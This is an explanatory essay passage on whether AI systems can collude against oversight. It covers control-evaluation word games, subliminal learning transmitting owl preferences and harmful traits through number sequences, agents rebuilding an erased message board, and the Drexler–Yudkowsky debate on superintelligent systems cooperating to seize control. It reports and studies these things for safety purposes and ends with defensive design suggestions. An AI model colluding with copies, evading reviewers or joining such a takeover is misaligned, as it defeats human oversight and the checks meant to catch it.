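Control evaluations, which test safeguards against models instructed to get around them, have also found that separate runs of one model sometimes settle on the same plan. A high match rate in such a test may reflect a shared preference rather than an ability to convey information. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) describes a word game for isolated instances that controls for this. Each of two words serves once as the target and once as the distractor, so a model that always favours the same word succeeds only half the time.

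### Training as a route between runs

Instances can also influence later ones through training. When a developer trains a model on transcripts from earlier runs, the new model can pick up habits from them, even if the operator deleted every note those runs left. Rewarding a habit during training can also pass it on to later instances, which may help explain why OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company erased it.

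Removing transcripts that show collusion may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them. The researchers instructed a *teacher* model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a *student* model on the rest. The student had started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards.

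Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

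The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student had started from different models. A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both begin with weights θ, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change d to those weights. On an input x, this changes the teacher's output by approximately J(x)d, where J(x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights change by

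s = ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the teacher's change and the student's is

d · s = η‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the input is about, the student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and they usually move partly in the same direction. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J(x) is different.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) later traced much of the effect to a small share of tokens, those where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training largely stopped the transfer. Paraphrasing the prompts usually stopped it too, which suggests the effect is fragile.

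Students acquired the traits only through training, and not when Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in a model's context instead. So subliminal learning doesn't give two running copies a new way to communicate, but it could pass on to a model's next generation a general willingness to side with other copies. Nobody has shown that it can transmit a detailed plan. Developers can reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each piece of training data, and by not using a suspect model's data to train other models that share its starting point.

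### Would more capable systems cooperate anyway?

These experiments bear on an older dispute about whether people can rely on one powerful AI system to check another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from a 2019 report, Eric Drexler argues that people can get trustworthy answers from systems that are not individually trustworthy. In his scheme, several different systems propose answers and others compete to find errors in them, so a single honest critic can expose a deception. Each system receives only the information its task requires. The models stay fixed and treat each problem as new, so they have no history of favours or betrayals. Competing proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

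Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, rejected this argument in an online discussion with Drexler. He argued that if 20 systems are much more intelligent than their designers, and all of them would do better by cooperating, the designers shouldn't expect to have ruled out every way for them to cooperate. Even two systems with unrelated goals could both gain by taking control from people and dividing what they won. They wouldn't need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely enough to do the same. Yudkowsky thought people couldn't join such an arrangement because they can't predict the systems well enough to know which would keep a bargain.

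Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something closer to a theorem than a general appeal to what smart entities can do. He thinks the argument wrongly treats every intelligent system as an agent with its own goals, when many could simply perform limited tasks. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubts that such systems could do enough to protect the world before stronger ones arrived. Drexler thinks they could, for example by designing defences and testing them against simulated attacks.

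The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple finds Drexler's case convincing for large groups of systems that people have carefully designed to prevent collusion, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that collusion becomes almost certain in an unconstrained two-player game, such as a debate, as the players approach superintelligence. He also favours methods in which AI systems only suggest where an algorithm should search. A bad suggestion slows the search but can't make the algorithm accept a wrong answer. In code review, an AI system could propose a proof that a program meets its specification, and a simple checker could verify it. Collusion between the worker and the reviewer couldn't get a false proof past the checker, though the specification could still be wrong.

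The experiments support Drexler's premise that similar systems collude more easily. Copies matched more often than different models, and agents from one family did better in the stag hunt than agents from four families. But different models also matched more often than people did, and programs written by different models worked together in the cooking game. Using models from different developers may therefore provide less diversity than Drexler's argument requires. The evidence on the number of agents is also mixed. Similarity led to less cooperation when there were more than two players, but larger groups colluded more in the wiki quiz, where a copy needed only one partner.

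Yudkowsky's premise that systems can cooperate by predicting one another has some support. Most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated with a supposedly similar player without exchanging a message. But some also trusted random similarity scores, and Yudkowsky's argument requires much more accurate predictions. The results from the cooking game suggest that newer models work better with unseen partners, at least when people ask them to.

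None of these experiments tests whether AI systems will have lasting goals that they would rather pursue with each other than with people. The researchers supplied the goals, usually as points in a game. The experiments also cannot show how systems far more capable than their designers would behave.

One worker with one reviewer is close to the two-player case that worries both Yudkowsky and Dalrymple. An operator who accepts Dalrymple's view would add reviewers based on different models and let any one of them block a change. The operator would also limit what each reviewer knows about the others, so a reviewer willing to collude can't tell whether the rest would go along.
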